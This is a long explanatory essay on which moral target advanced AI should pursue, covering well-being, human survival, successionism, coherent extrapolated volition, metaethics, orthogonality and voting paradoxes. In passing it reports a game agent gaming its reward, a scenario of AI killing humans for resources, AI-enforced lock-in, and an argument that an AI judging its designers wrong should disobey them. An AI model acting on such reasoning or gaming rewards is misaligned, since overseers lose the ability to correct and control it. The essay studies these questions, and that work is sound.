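# What should advanced AI aim at? Well-being, the survival of humanity, or better successors

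## What is being chosen, and what are the candidate targets?

Several companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Such systems could shape the long-run future more than people do, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what they should aim at. Some want them to produce as much well-being as possible, in whatever beings can enjoy it. Others want them to keep humanity alive and in charge of its own affairs, and a few would welcome AI as humanity's replacement. Such an aim is a target, or moral end-point, and it can be either a particular state of the world or a standard for judging states. The worry behind the debate goes back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be very sure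 it is the purpose they want.

### Why leaving the matter open is also a choice

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, that without a view of where society should be heading, market competition and rivalry between states will set its direction. On his view, building very capable AI and letting people use it as they please, without ever deciding what it is all for, would settle that question by accident. He sees little reason to expect the result to come close to the best that people could have had.

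Something like this already happens on a small scale. AI systems often have missing or contradictory instructions for a situation, such as when a user asks how to vote or wants help with a coup. What the system does then depends on the character its developer gave it. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, by MacAskill and Tom Davidson, compares developers to people who pick the future workforce for all of humanity. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that only a few people have primary responsibility for that character, even in the leading companies.

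The far future may not contain good things unless someone aims for them. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human minds are only one way of doing what they do, and far from the most efficient. They think features such as consciousness and happiness will last mainly if something powerful enough to preserve them prefers a world that contains them.

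### Lock-in

Societies have undone bad choices before, and a badly chosen target would matter much less if people could replace it later. Lock-in, a choice of values or institutions that later generations cannot or never will undo, is a reason to doubt that they could. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers who could change course but never will produce the same result as rulers who can't. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. On this definition lock-in comes in degrees, and a locked-in society may still change a good deal within a narrower range of long-run outcomes.

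MacAskill describes how AI could bring this about. In his scenario, one state or alliance comes to dominate the world after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches people across the full range of tasks) and wants its constitution to last for ever.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts that AGI in charge, or builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution and to watch for attempts to build machines that do not.
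3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still hold to their first goals.

Other limits on how long a regime can last could also disappear. Regimes now change partly because rulers die and their successors have somewhat different values, but a ruler that was a digital mind need not die. A regime able to design its citizens could also make them sincerely like it. Even a government that was secure for only a short time might become permanent, if it used ten secure years to obtain the next twenty, and those to obtain forty more.

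MacAskill is not confident in the particular mechanisms of lock-in, but he expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly it might go, to shrink by about a third this century. Holden Karnofsky is more guarded. He has argued at length that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he picks out lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. The four steps above also rest on a large assumption, that somebody can build an AGI which reliably pursues the goal they give it. Otherwise nobody can preserve a constitution in this way, though an AI with an unintended goal might entrench that goal instead. If somebody can build such an AGI, it matters a great deal which goal they pick and on what authority.

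### Three questions

The phrase "aligning AI with human values" covers three separate problems: how to make an AI pursue any target at all, which target is best, and who is entitled to choose it.

Making an AI follow a target is hard even when the target is simple. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled collecting points instead of finishing the race. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who has already decided that the AI should promote happiness. The programmer still needs a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and those scores must track happiness.

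One response is to let the machine learn values instead of writing them down. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises two philosophical difficulties. A system that learns its final values seems to need a further standard for judging them, and it is unclear how anyone could identify a system's values from its physical or computational structure. He treats which values the system should learn as a separate, ethical question. That question remains even if a machine learns from human conduct, because someone has to decide whose conduct it learns from and whether to exclude cruel and fanatical people.

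Still, the technical and ethical problems affect each other. Engineers who train a system to maximise a score will find it natural to give it a moral theory that also maximises something. It is less obvious how the same methods would produce a system that respects rights regardless of its score. The choice of training method could therefore influence the choice of target without anyone having argued for that target.

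On the question of who may choose, the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold describe a "destination" problem that would remain even after complete success on the other two counts. Machines that are morally better than people might guide people so well that they hardly notice the constraints, but they would still have given up part of their autonomy. A 2026 essay from Forethought argues instead that, on several plausible views, a system is desirable because it makes good decisions, not because it includes democratic input, particularly when the decisions affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans. If so, the right to choose would more or less follow from choosing well. That is a substantial moral claim, and it helps only if people who disagree about the target can still recognise when an AI makes good decisions.

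### Well-being and moral status

Nearly every candidate target uses the idea of well-being, which is what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Not all goodness is well-being in this sense; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Well-being also includes only what is good for someone in itself. This excludes wealth, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes as valuable only as a means to something else.

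Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists only in pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, or what they would want if they knew the facts. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people in a way that neither pleasure nor desire fully explains.

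Robert Nozick's experience machine shows where hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories disagree. The machine would give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you thought best. It might seem to you that you were writing a great novel. You would not know that you were plugged in, and the machine would never break down. A hedonist thinks plugging in is good for you if it feels better than the alternative. A desire theorist will object that you wanted to write a novel and have not written one. An objective-list theorist will object that you have achieved nothing and are badly mistaken about your own life. If someone knows all the facts and wants only pleasant experience, the desire theorist no longer objects to the machine, but the objective-list theorist still does, for the same reasons.

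Many people take the case to refute hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing the view so quickly, because hedonists can reply that people who value novels and friendships for their own sake tend to get more pleasure out of life than people who chase pleasure directly. On this view, our reluctance to plug in may be a useful habit but poor evidence about what is good for us. The disagreement matters for AI because a system that aimed at well-being as hedonists understand it might build something very like the machine.

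To get from one life to a whole future one needs a way of adding up. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about the outcome with the largest sum of well-being. Write *w*₁ for the well-being in the first life, *w*₂ for that in the second, and so on through all *n* lives that an outcome contains. The value of the outcome is then

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

where a life worse than no life at all counts as a negative number. Two things raise the sum: making existing lives better, and adding new lives that are worth living. The formula has no term for what kind of being lives them.

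It does presuppose that we know which beings to include, which depends on their moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally to some degree for its own sake. For a utilitarian, this means its pleasures, pains and other interests go into the sum. Other philosophers think moral status gives us reasons to treat a being in certain ways even when another action would produce a larger sum. We may not ordinarily kill a being with full moral status, the highest degree, even to save several others like it. Most people grant this status to all human adults and infants, but philosophers have found it very difficult to explain why without extending it to many animals. The usual proposed grounds, such as sentience and sophisticated thought, come in degrees, so anyone who relies on them must also defend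 a threshold, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out. Conscious machines would raise the same difficulty, and there could be very many of them.

### The candidates

Five targets dominate the discussion. One is the greatest well-being. People who favour it often have total utilitarianism in mind, and some look forward to hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. The essay *Will Welfareans get to experience the future* illustrates the motive with the concern that, even if humans built themselves a flourishing civilisation, the beings capable of the best lives might never exist, because those who do not exist yet cannot arrange to be created.

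Another candidate target is the survival of humanity. The opposite view, successionism, holds that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to replace us. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a May 2026 article by Sigal Samuel, reports on a New York symposium about the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Successionists do not all value the same thing in a successor. Intelligence and happiness are different grounds for preferring one, because a highly intelligent machine might feel nothing.

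The last two candidates don't specify a good outcome directly. One is to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea best known as coherent extrapolated volition. The other is to aim for a society well placed to choose an outcome later, which MacAskill calls viatopia.

| Target | What counts as success | What the world could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest well-being | The largest possible sum of well-being, in beings of any kind | Humanity, if other beings produce more well-being from the same resources |
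| Preserving humanity | Human beings continue to exist and, on most versions, to run their own affairs | The well-being that other kinds of being might have had |
| More intelligent or happier successors | Minds that surpass ours inherit the future | Humanity; happiness too, if only intelligence counts |
| What people would want on reflection | The world fits the wishes people would have after learning and thinking more | Whatever those people would not come to care about, perhaps including other species |
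| No final target yet | Society stays safe, and able to change course, until it knows better where to go | Time, and the benefits of committing earlier |

### A future without humans

An imagined case shows how these targets differ. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that an extinction scenario may seem bad because it involves violence, violated consent or frustrated preferences, none of which it has to include. So suppose that, over several centuries, people freely decide to have fewer children, until the last humans die peacefully of old age. Conscious machines live on and spread through the galaxy. They never suffer, and they enjoy vastly more happiness than all the humans who ever lived. Should a powerful AI aim at a future like this?

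A total utilitarian who is also a hedonist has to say yes, unless some other future contains still more happiness. If the resources that support one happy human could support a hundred equally happy machines, replacing the human multiplies the happiness those resources produce by a hundred. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has argued that we should embrace a universe of "blissful robots". Total utilitarians with another theory of well-being would ask whether the machines get what they want, know anything or have friends, but they would not object to the absence of humans in itself.

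The case is a failure for anyone who aims to preserve humanity, however happy the machines are. It meets the target of those who want happier successors. Those who want more intelligent successors cannot yet tell whether it meets theirs, because the description leaves out how intelligent the machines are.

It is harder to say what follows if the target is what people would want on reflection. The last humans went willingly, but they might have chosen differently had they understood more. The answer also depends on whose reflection counts. People alive today might well want their descendants to continue, while the machines, if they had a say, would presumably be glad to exist. Someone who doesn't want to settle on a final target yet will ask whether the machines can still change course. A galaxy of curious, argumentative and happy minds might keep looking for something better. If the machines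 can only feel bliss, no one will be able to keep looking, and the AI will have made a final choice.

In a violent version of this case, the AI kills the last humans because it needs their resources. A total utilitarian would count the deaths as a real but finite loss, which future happiness can outweigh. Anyone who thinks that humans have full moral status will call the killing wrong, even if they agree that it leads to a better world.

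Another question is who should decide. A critic quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, imagines a superintelligence that judges humanity unfit to live and resolves to replace it with a worthier species. The critic writes that people would be entitled to object and do their best to prevent this, however strongly the true theory of morality supported it. The critic would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered the question for itself. On this view, the machine might be right about which future is best and still lack the authority to act.

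## Can any target be shown to be the right one?

The critic who feared a machine with superior morals granted that it might be right about which future is best. This assumes that the question has a right answer, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. How we could justify a target depends on which of them are correct.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For them, justifying a target means giving good evidence or arguments that it is the best one. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) compares such truths to theorems, which are the same whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial proves them. Anti-realists think there are no such truths. On the simplest anti-realist view, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it, so the most anyone can show is that a target fits what somebody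 values.

But preferences are often hasty or ill-informed, so some philosophers hold a third view, that the right target is the one people would endorse after suitable reflection. How far this differs from the other two views depends on what "suitable" means. If there is one correct way to reflect, the view is close to realism, but if people decide for themselves how to reflect, they may still reach different answers.

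Suppose one person wants AI to fill the galaxy with hedonium and another wants it to keep humanity going. A realist will say that at least one of them is mistaken about what is best. A simple subjectivist will say that neither has to be mistaken, as long as they have the facts right. On the third view, either of them could be wrong about what they would want after more thought.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% anti-realism. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. The survey figures are a reason to take realism seriously, but they don't identify a target for AI, because realists disagree about what the moral facts are.

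### Do we observe that pleasure is good?

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023) that we observe moral facts whenever something feels good or bad. Her claim is about intrinsic goodness, or being good in itself. On her view, pleasure is intrinsically good, while cake is good only for the pleasure it gives.

Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After listing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that can be described only as "good" and "bad". She argues that an accurate description of these experiences therefore already contains a value. She also thinks that we get our ideas of intrinsic good and bad from these feelings. Someone who had never felt pleasure or pain might still want things, but would not understand what it means for something to be worth wanting for itself. She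 concludes that "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same, and that we can find out which of two states of affairs is intrinsically better by working out how much pleasant and unpleasant experience each contains.

G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this sort by pointing out that "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. On her view, a torturer's enjoyment is intrinsically good but still bad all things considered, because a disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm. She thinks it makes no sense to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. That may well be true, but it is not enough for her argument, because people who think that knowledge and friendship are also good in themselves can agree that pleasure is always good in some way. And even if we first learn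 what goodness is from pleasure, we might later find it in other things.

Anti-realists object instead that pain is bad only because we mind it. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps with pain, although the sensations stay the same. Rawlette answers that pain has at least two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, which can occur separately. Some patients on morphine, or with certain brain lesions, still feel the sensation but not the badness. She denies that the missing part is just an urge to avoid the sensation, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without any conscious pain.

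She also describes the doctor Paul Brand's attempt to protect leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. He gave them gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned of damage, but they ignored the warnings. When he tried a system that hurt them somewhere they could still feel, they switched it off. This is good evidence that pain has a felt quality that moves people in a way information does not. It is weaker evidence for realism, because an anti-realist can accept this and say the quality is bad only because creatures like us hate it.

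Suppose Rawlette is right about all this. I know that my pleasure is good by having it, but I never have yours. Her argument may then show at most that pleasure is good for the one who feels it, which gives each of us a reason to pursue our own and gives nobody, human or machine, a reason to maximise the total. She has three replies:

- Pain does not seem to the sufferer to be a reason for the sufferer alone. It seems to call for help from anyone who can give it.
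- The feeling of badness contains no reference to any particular person who should act. It bears on action only because actions can cause or prevent it, and other people's actions can do that as well as mine.
- There is probably no deep self that both acts now and feels the results later, only a web of connected memories, desires and beliefs. If my future pain gives me a reason to act even so, it is hard to see why yours does not.

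None of these replies settles the matter. How pain seems to the sufferer could be misleading, and a feeling can refer to nobody in particular without referring to everybody. The third reply is the strongest, but someone could accept it and conclude instead that they have less reason to care about their own future than they thought. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and could not see how to prove that a rational person should ignore it when deciding what to aim at.

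### Can a superintelligence have any goal at all?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If there are moral facts, the thesis gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would find them and adopt the right target without our help. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant AI might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. There are some minor exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with the goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

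The thesis draws partly on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone without some desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. So the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. It is also only about which minds are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios, in which an AI turns the Earth into paperclips, as highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. That could be a fair point about which minds are likely to exist, but it wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim.

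Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for Bostrom's narrow kind of intelligence but not for the general kind that people have. They argue that a person brought up to count sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and ask why a superintelligence could not do the same. Dung replies that it could, but might have no motive to. An AI that wanted only paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics and still keep its goal, because it would see that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

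Cleverer people do seem to be better at moral reasoning. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the last century supported the Nazis. But scientists have human motives, and we can't assume that an AI would have them too. The boat-racing agent that circled for points became very good at collecting a reward that nobody would have chosen on reflection.

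A more ambitious argument comes from Olle Häggström. Suppose that moral realism is true and that a superintelligence could know the moral facts. Suppose also that internalism is true, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is to some extent motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would apparently have to be motivated to act well. Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but internalism will not have prevented the killing.

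### The case that reasoning agents converge

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from intelligence without assuming that moral facts exist.

1. Programmers cannot fully specify most goals in advance. Even an AI that is supposed to make paperclips needs to know whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper.
2. It must therefore learn what its goal is, by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
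3. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's later selves. Someone who never cared about pain on future Tuesdays would book painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic, and would then have to stop her Tuesday self from cancelling.
4. Software can copy and alter itself, so an AI will find no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Nor will it find one between itself and the designers whose purposes it carries on.
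5. There is no sharp line between those designers and other people either. The AI will end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives this argument about a 30% chance of being right, because each step is plausible on its own but all of them together are much less so. He also allows that the argument would fail for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of one alloy and one shape. The fourth and fifth steps look weakest to an outsider. An AI could give most weight to the goals closest to its own even without a sharp line between those and other goals, just as we treat day and night differently although one shades into the other.

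The Kantian argument is bolder. In Korsgaard's version, reflective beings cannot act without reasons, and they get their reasons from a conception of who they are. Since your humanity is the source of your reasons, you must value it in order to act. "Humanity" here means roughly the capacity to reflect and choose one's ends, so a machine might have it. If the argument works and a superintelligence has to be an agent of this kind, it could not coherently treat that capacity as worthless. Like Rawlette, though, Korsgaard starts from the individual and needs a further step to show that other people matter too. Allan Gibbard objects that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering in the world as possible could be perfectly coherent. Kantians have to find an inconsistency in this Caligula's outlook, and it is not obvious where it lies.

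### One end-point of reflection, or several?

Careful reflection might lead people to agree even if intelligence alone would not. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an online essay, defines a moral endpoint as a point from which no further moral progress is possible by its own standards. Facts rule out many candidates, because people who pay attention eventually abandon policies that fail. Others are ruled out because their beliefs don't fit together. The essay's example comes from ancient China, where Mencius held that human nature is good and Xunzi that it is bad. It would be odd to think people naturally good and Confucian rites essential for improving them, or people naturally bad and the rites useless.

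That still leaves two coherent outlooks. More evidence about human nature might decide between them, but somebody who prizes self-expression above all may always favour a different one from somebody who prizes perfection. In a starker case, the view that life should not exist anywhere, which might follow from caring only about reducing suffering, appears as consistent as the view that the universe should be full of happy life. If reflection could end in only one view, and the pressure towards it were strong enough, we could stop worrying about the far future, since it would turn out the same whatever we did.

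One commenter on the essay doubts that there are end-points. On this view, what we call moral progress is mostly adaptation to material circumstances, and people will keep finding new things to want unless somebody locks their values in. A realist could instead accept that there are several end-points, since two outlooks can both be stable and consistent while one of them is false. In that case, consistency would not be enough to tell us we have found the truth.

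### Would people accept the correct view and act on it?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether, under reasonably good conditions with no extinction or early lock-in, most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated by it. It calls this WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate and motivational". This would require a fairly unusual motive, the desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks it best. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but lacks that desire.

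People with very different outlooks agree on a lot, including the value of health and wealth. Forethought thinks much of this agreement will break down, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a hedonist and a desire theorist both want people to be healthy, but given enough technology, the hedonist may want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss, which might contain hardly any desires to satisfy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now even if they would move far apart with more reflection.

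Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. We judge it by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Part of that progress also came from oppressed groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and future engineers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude.

AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they dislike. Similarly, you may suspect that after a million years of reflection you would see no special reason to spend money on your partner's birthday, and still buy the present. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most of us want only a limited amount for ourselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion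 a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

Forethought mainly argues that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct morality may well strike most people as alien. If internalism is also true, people may avoid learning about a morality that would make them act against their interests. If internalism is false, they may learn about it and carry on as before, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

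If realism is false, there is less reason to expect people to agree. To share a target, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They might also differ over how to reflect, such as how much weight to give their first intuitions against a theory's simplicity. Forethought calls these open choices "free parameters" and sees no reason to expect people with different starting points to settle them all the same way.

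The first half of this argument is partly guesswork, since nobody knows how strange the correct morality would seem. The second half is more persuasive, but its importance depends on another of Forethought's premises, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many quite different futures were nearly as good as the best, rough agreement would be enough. Forethought puts more hope in trade between people with different values than in those people coming to agree.

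### Choosing a target without knowing whether realism is true

Anyone who chooses a target now has to do so without knowing whether realism is true. Subjectivists reject realism but still think that things matter, because people care about them, and a future full of misery would still be terrible by almost everyone's standards. So the fear that nothing would matter otherwise is not a good reason to assume that realism is true.

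AI could be dangerous even if Hume was wrong and superintelligent minds converged on the correct values, so it may be a mistake to plan only for the case where he was right. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) argues that it is wishful to expect such minds to be friendly to us, because even machines we had built to be friendly might discover some higher purpose and realise that humans do not matter. Sekatskaya argues that, if realism is true, an AI that found its designers' values to be objectively wrong would have a duty to disobey them. From the outside, it might be very hard to tell such an AI from one that has a faulty goal and argues well.

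The possibility that moral realism is true is a reason to keep open the chance of learning more, since a target that seems obvious today could be the wrong one. It is not a good reason to leave an AI without guidance and expect it to do right. Anti-realists who care about what they would want on reflection have a similar reason to keep learning. A subjectivist who is content with their present values has less reason to wait, and subjectivism alone does not oblige them to consult anyone else.

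Some parts of a target are easier to justify than others. Realists such as Rawlette think severe pain is bad in itself, and subjectivists can point out that almost everyone who feels it wants it to stop. Whoever chooses the target can therefore be fairly confident that it should include avoiding agony, even if they are much less confident that it should be the greatest possible sum of pleasure.

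## Whose values should count, and how could they be combined?

Nearly everyone could agree that a powerful AI should avoid causing agony and still disagree about what else it should aim at. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because of this disagreement, we should look for fair principles that people with different moral outlooks can accept, instead of trying to find the true morality and install it in machines.

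His first reason is that no moral theory we have is good enough to trust on its own, since each either leaves a great deal undecided or has implications that strike most people as wrong. His second is that someone who did find the true theory would have no reliable way to convince the rest of us. People can argue carefully and in good faith and still disagree about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. So anyone who built AI around a single moral doctrine would be imposing it on others, even if it was true.

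Having AI do whatever each person asks could harm them, even if it seems simpler. King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for, and people often want things that will hurt them. An AI could study their choices instead of their words, but people get used to having little, so an AI that watched how the very poor behave might conclude that they want hardly anything. With either method, the AI would still need a way to decide what to do when people want incompatible things.

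### Three routes to fair principles

The most familiar approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already support for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. One person may support them because she thinks life is sacred, and another because they have a good record of preventing misery. But agreement declines as the principles become more useful. Most people accept rights against violence, which only rule out certain actions, while fewer accept rights to food and health care, which would give an AI something to aim for.

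Ethical codes for AI have a similar weakness. A 2019 review of 84 of them found that they converged on five principles, including fairness. But some people who endorse fairness mean only that a system should be unbiased, while others mean that everyone should share in the benefits. Companies had written more of the codes than any other kind of organisation, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South America.

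Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles for AI without knowing their own wealth, country or moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and would probably want to keep some control over it. More tentatively, he suggests they might insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people most. But the result depends on who the choosers might turn out to be. Someone who knows they will be a living human has good reason to protect humanity, while someone who might be a cow, or a digital mind that nobody has built yet, may care much more about how such beings fare. We have to decide whose interests count before we can set up the veil, so it can't settle that question.

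The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, by voting or by some formula. Voting has an advantage over hypothetical agreement because people have really endorsed the result, but it may not produce a stable result.

### How majority voting can go round in a circle

Suppose three groups of equal size must choose between three targets.

- Hedonists want the greatest well-being. They put humanity second, because humans at least feel pleasure, while highly intelligent successors might feel nothing.
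- Humanists want humanity to survive. They put intelligent successors second, because these might carry on our science and art, which hedonium would not.
- Successionists, in this example, want minds greater than ours. They put well-being second, because the happiest possible beings would at least be something new, and humanity last.

The table shows each group's ranking, with a score out of ten for how much it values each target.

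| Group | Greatest well-being | Preserving humanity | More intelligent successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonists | 1st (10) | 2nd (9) | 3rd (0) |
| Humanists | 3rd (0) | 1st (10) | 2nd (4) |
| Successionists | 2nd (6) | 3rd (0) | 1st (10) |

We can set the scores aside for now and have the groups vote on two aims at a time. Well-being beats humanity by two groups to one, because hedonists and successionists both prefer it. Humanity beats successors with the votes of the hedonists and humanists, but successors beat well-being with the votes of the humanists and successionists. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's ranking is consistent.

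Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner, because the target left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between well-being and humanity, well-being wins and then loses to successors. If it is between humanity and successors, humanity wins and then loses to well-being. If it is between successors and well-being, successors win and then lose to humanity.

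Changing how rankings are counted will not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can always turn individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three mild conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the outcome.

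The scores offer a way to choose, since they contain more information than rankings. Humanity gets 19 points, well-being 16 and successors 14, so humanity wins. But suppose the successionists feel twice as strongly as the others, and we double their scores to reflect this. Successors now get 24 points, well-being 22 and humanity 19, so humanity falls from first to last. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and there is no agreed unit for this.

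### Coherent extrapolated volition

A vote also takes people's views as they are, and majorities have at times accepted practices that we now find appalling. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer.

1. It models the minds of all living humans, in as much detail as it needs.
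2. It works out what each person would want with more knowledge and more time to think. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then in this sense Fred wants box B.
3. It takes into account who people wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The better Fred would be horrified by the killing, so the AI doesn't count it among Fred's wishes.
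4. It models how people would influence each other as they learned and changed, since nobody develops their values alone.
5. It looks for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people would share them and few would strongly oppose them. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering the future in one particular direction.
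6. It asks whether people would want this procedure at all, and replaces it or shuts down if they would not.

Yudkowsky was still revising the proposal when he published it, and already doubted that the weights in step 5 belonged in the starting procedure, because a rule that requires compromise makes it hard to agree on a better rule. He meant the procedure as a way of finding out what people want, and did not assume that they would choose to live under it permanently.

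He also thought it fairer than letting programmers install their own ideals. Programmers are ordinary people, and he saw no reason for their votes to count for more than anyone else's. As a test, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who have the skill to build a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side would accept advice to install the other's values, but both might accept advice to extrapolate everyone's volition, each expecting the result to prove it right. The same advice would have helped the ancient Greeks. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a reference site about AI alignment, supposes that they would otherwise have built an AI to promote glorious deaths in battle.

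This is a good argument against installing a fixed list of values, but the procedure is not neutral either. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a superintelligence must distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a flashing pattern that hacks the brain. Flattery, charisma and peer pressure fall between the two, and people disagree about which of them a good process of reflection would leave out. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final answers, and that handing the decision to humanity is itself somebody's decision.

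People can also agree on a procedure more easily before they know what it will produce. Ancient Greeks who foresaw a future without glorious deaths might have switched the machine off. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. This would guard against a technical disaster, but it would also let one person, judging by present values, block a future that is merely unfamiliar.

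### Who is included?

Only humans alive today have a say in Yudkowsky's procedure. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other animals. First, if animals ought to have a say, people who had thought about it would realise this and give them one, whereas including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Second, an extrapolated animal might want things that are monstrous by our standards. Third, living humans are an obvious group to settle on because they can support or fight the project, which animals cannot.

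Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally justify including only the people who build the AI. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, which is mainly about avoiding conflict. That reason explains why a sensible project would want to satisfy people who could stop it, but it gives no reason to think that a cow's interests matter less. It doesn't clearly support equal votes for humans either. A commenter points out that avoiding conflict might mean giving each person enough influence to have no reason to fight, which would leave researchers, investors and regulators with far more than an equal share.

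Arbital instead justifies including young children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot object, on the grounds of fairness and because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. But future people and digital minds will live in it too. Giving them votes would be hard in practice, though that is no reason to ignore their interests. Which future people exist depends on what the AI does, so it would need a target before it could consult them. Digital minds could be copied, so giving each one a vote would let anyone with enough computers create a majority.

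Some defenders think this needs no special provision, since well-informed humans would give other beings whatever consideration they are owed. Arbital adds that few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence has made everyone rich, so a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty should be able to prevent it. Bostrom's parliamentary model, originally meant for people unsure which moral theory is right, could give them that power by letting delegates use their limited influence on the issues they care about most.

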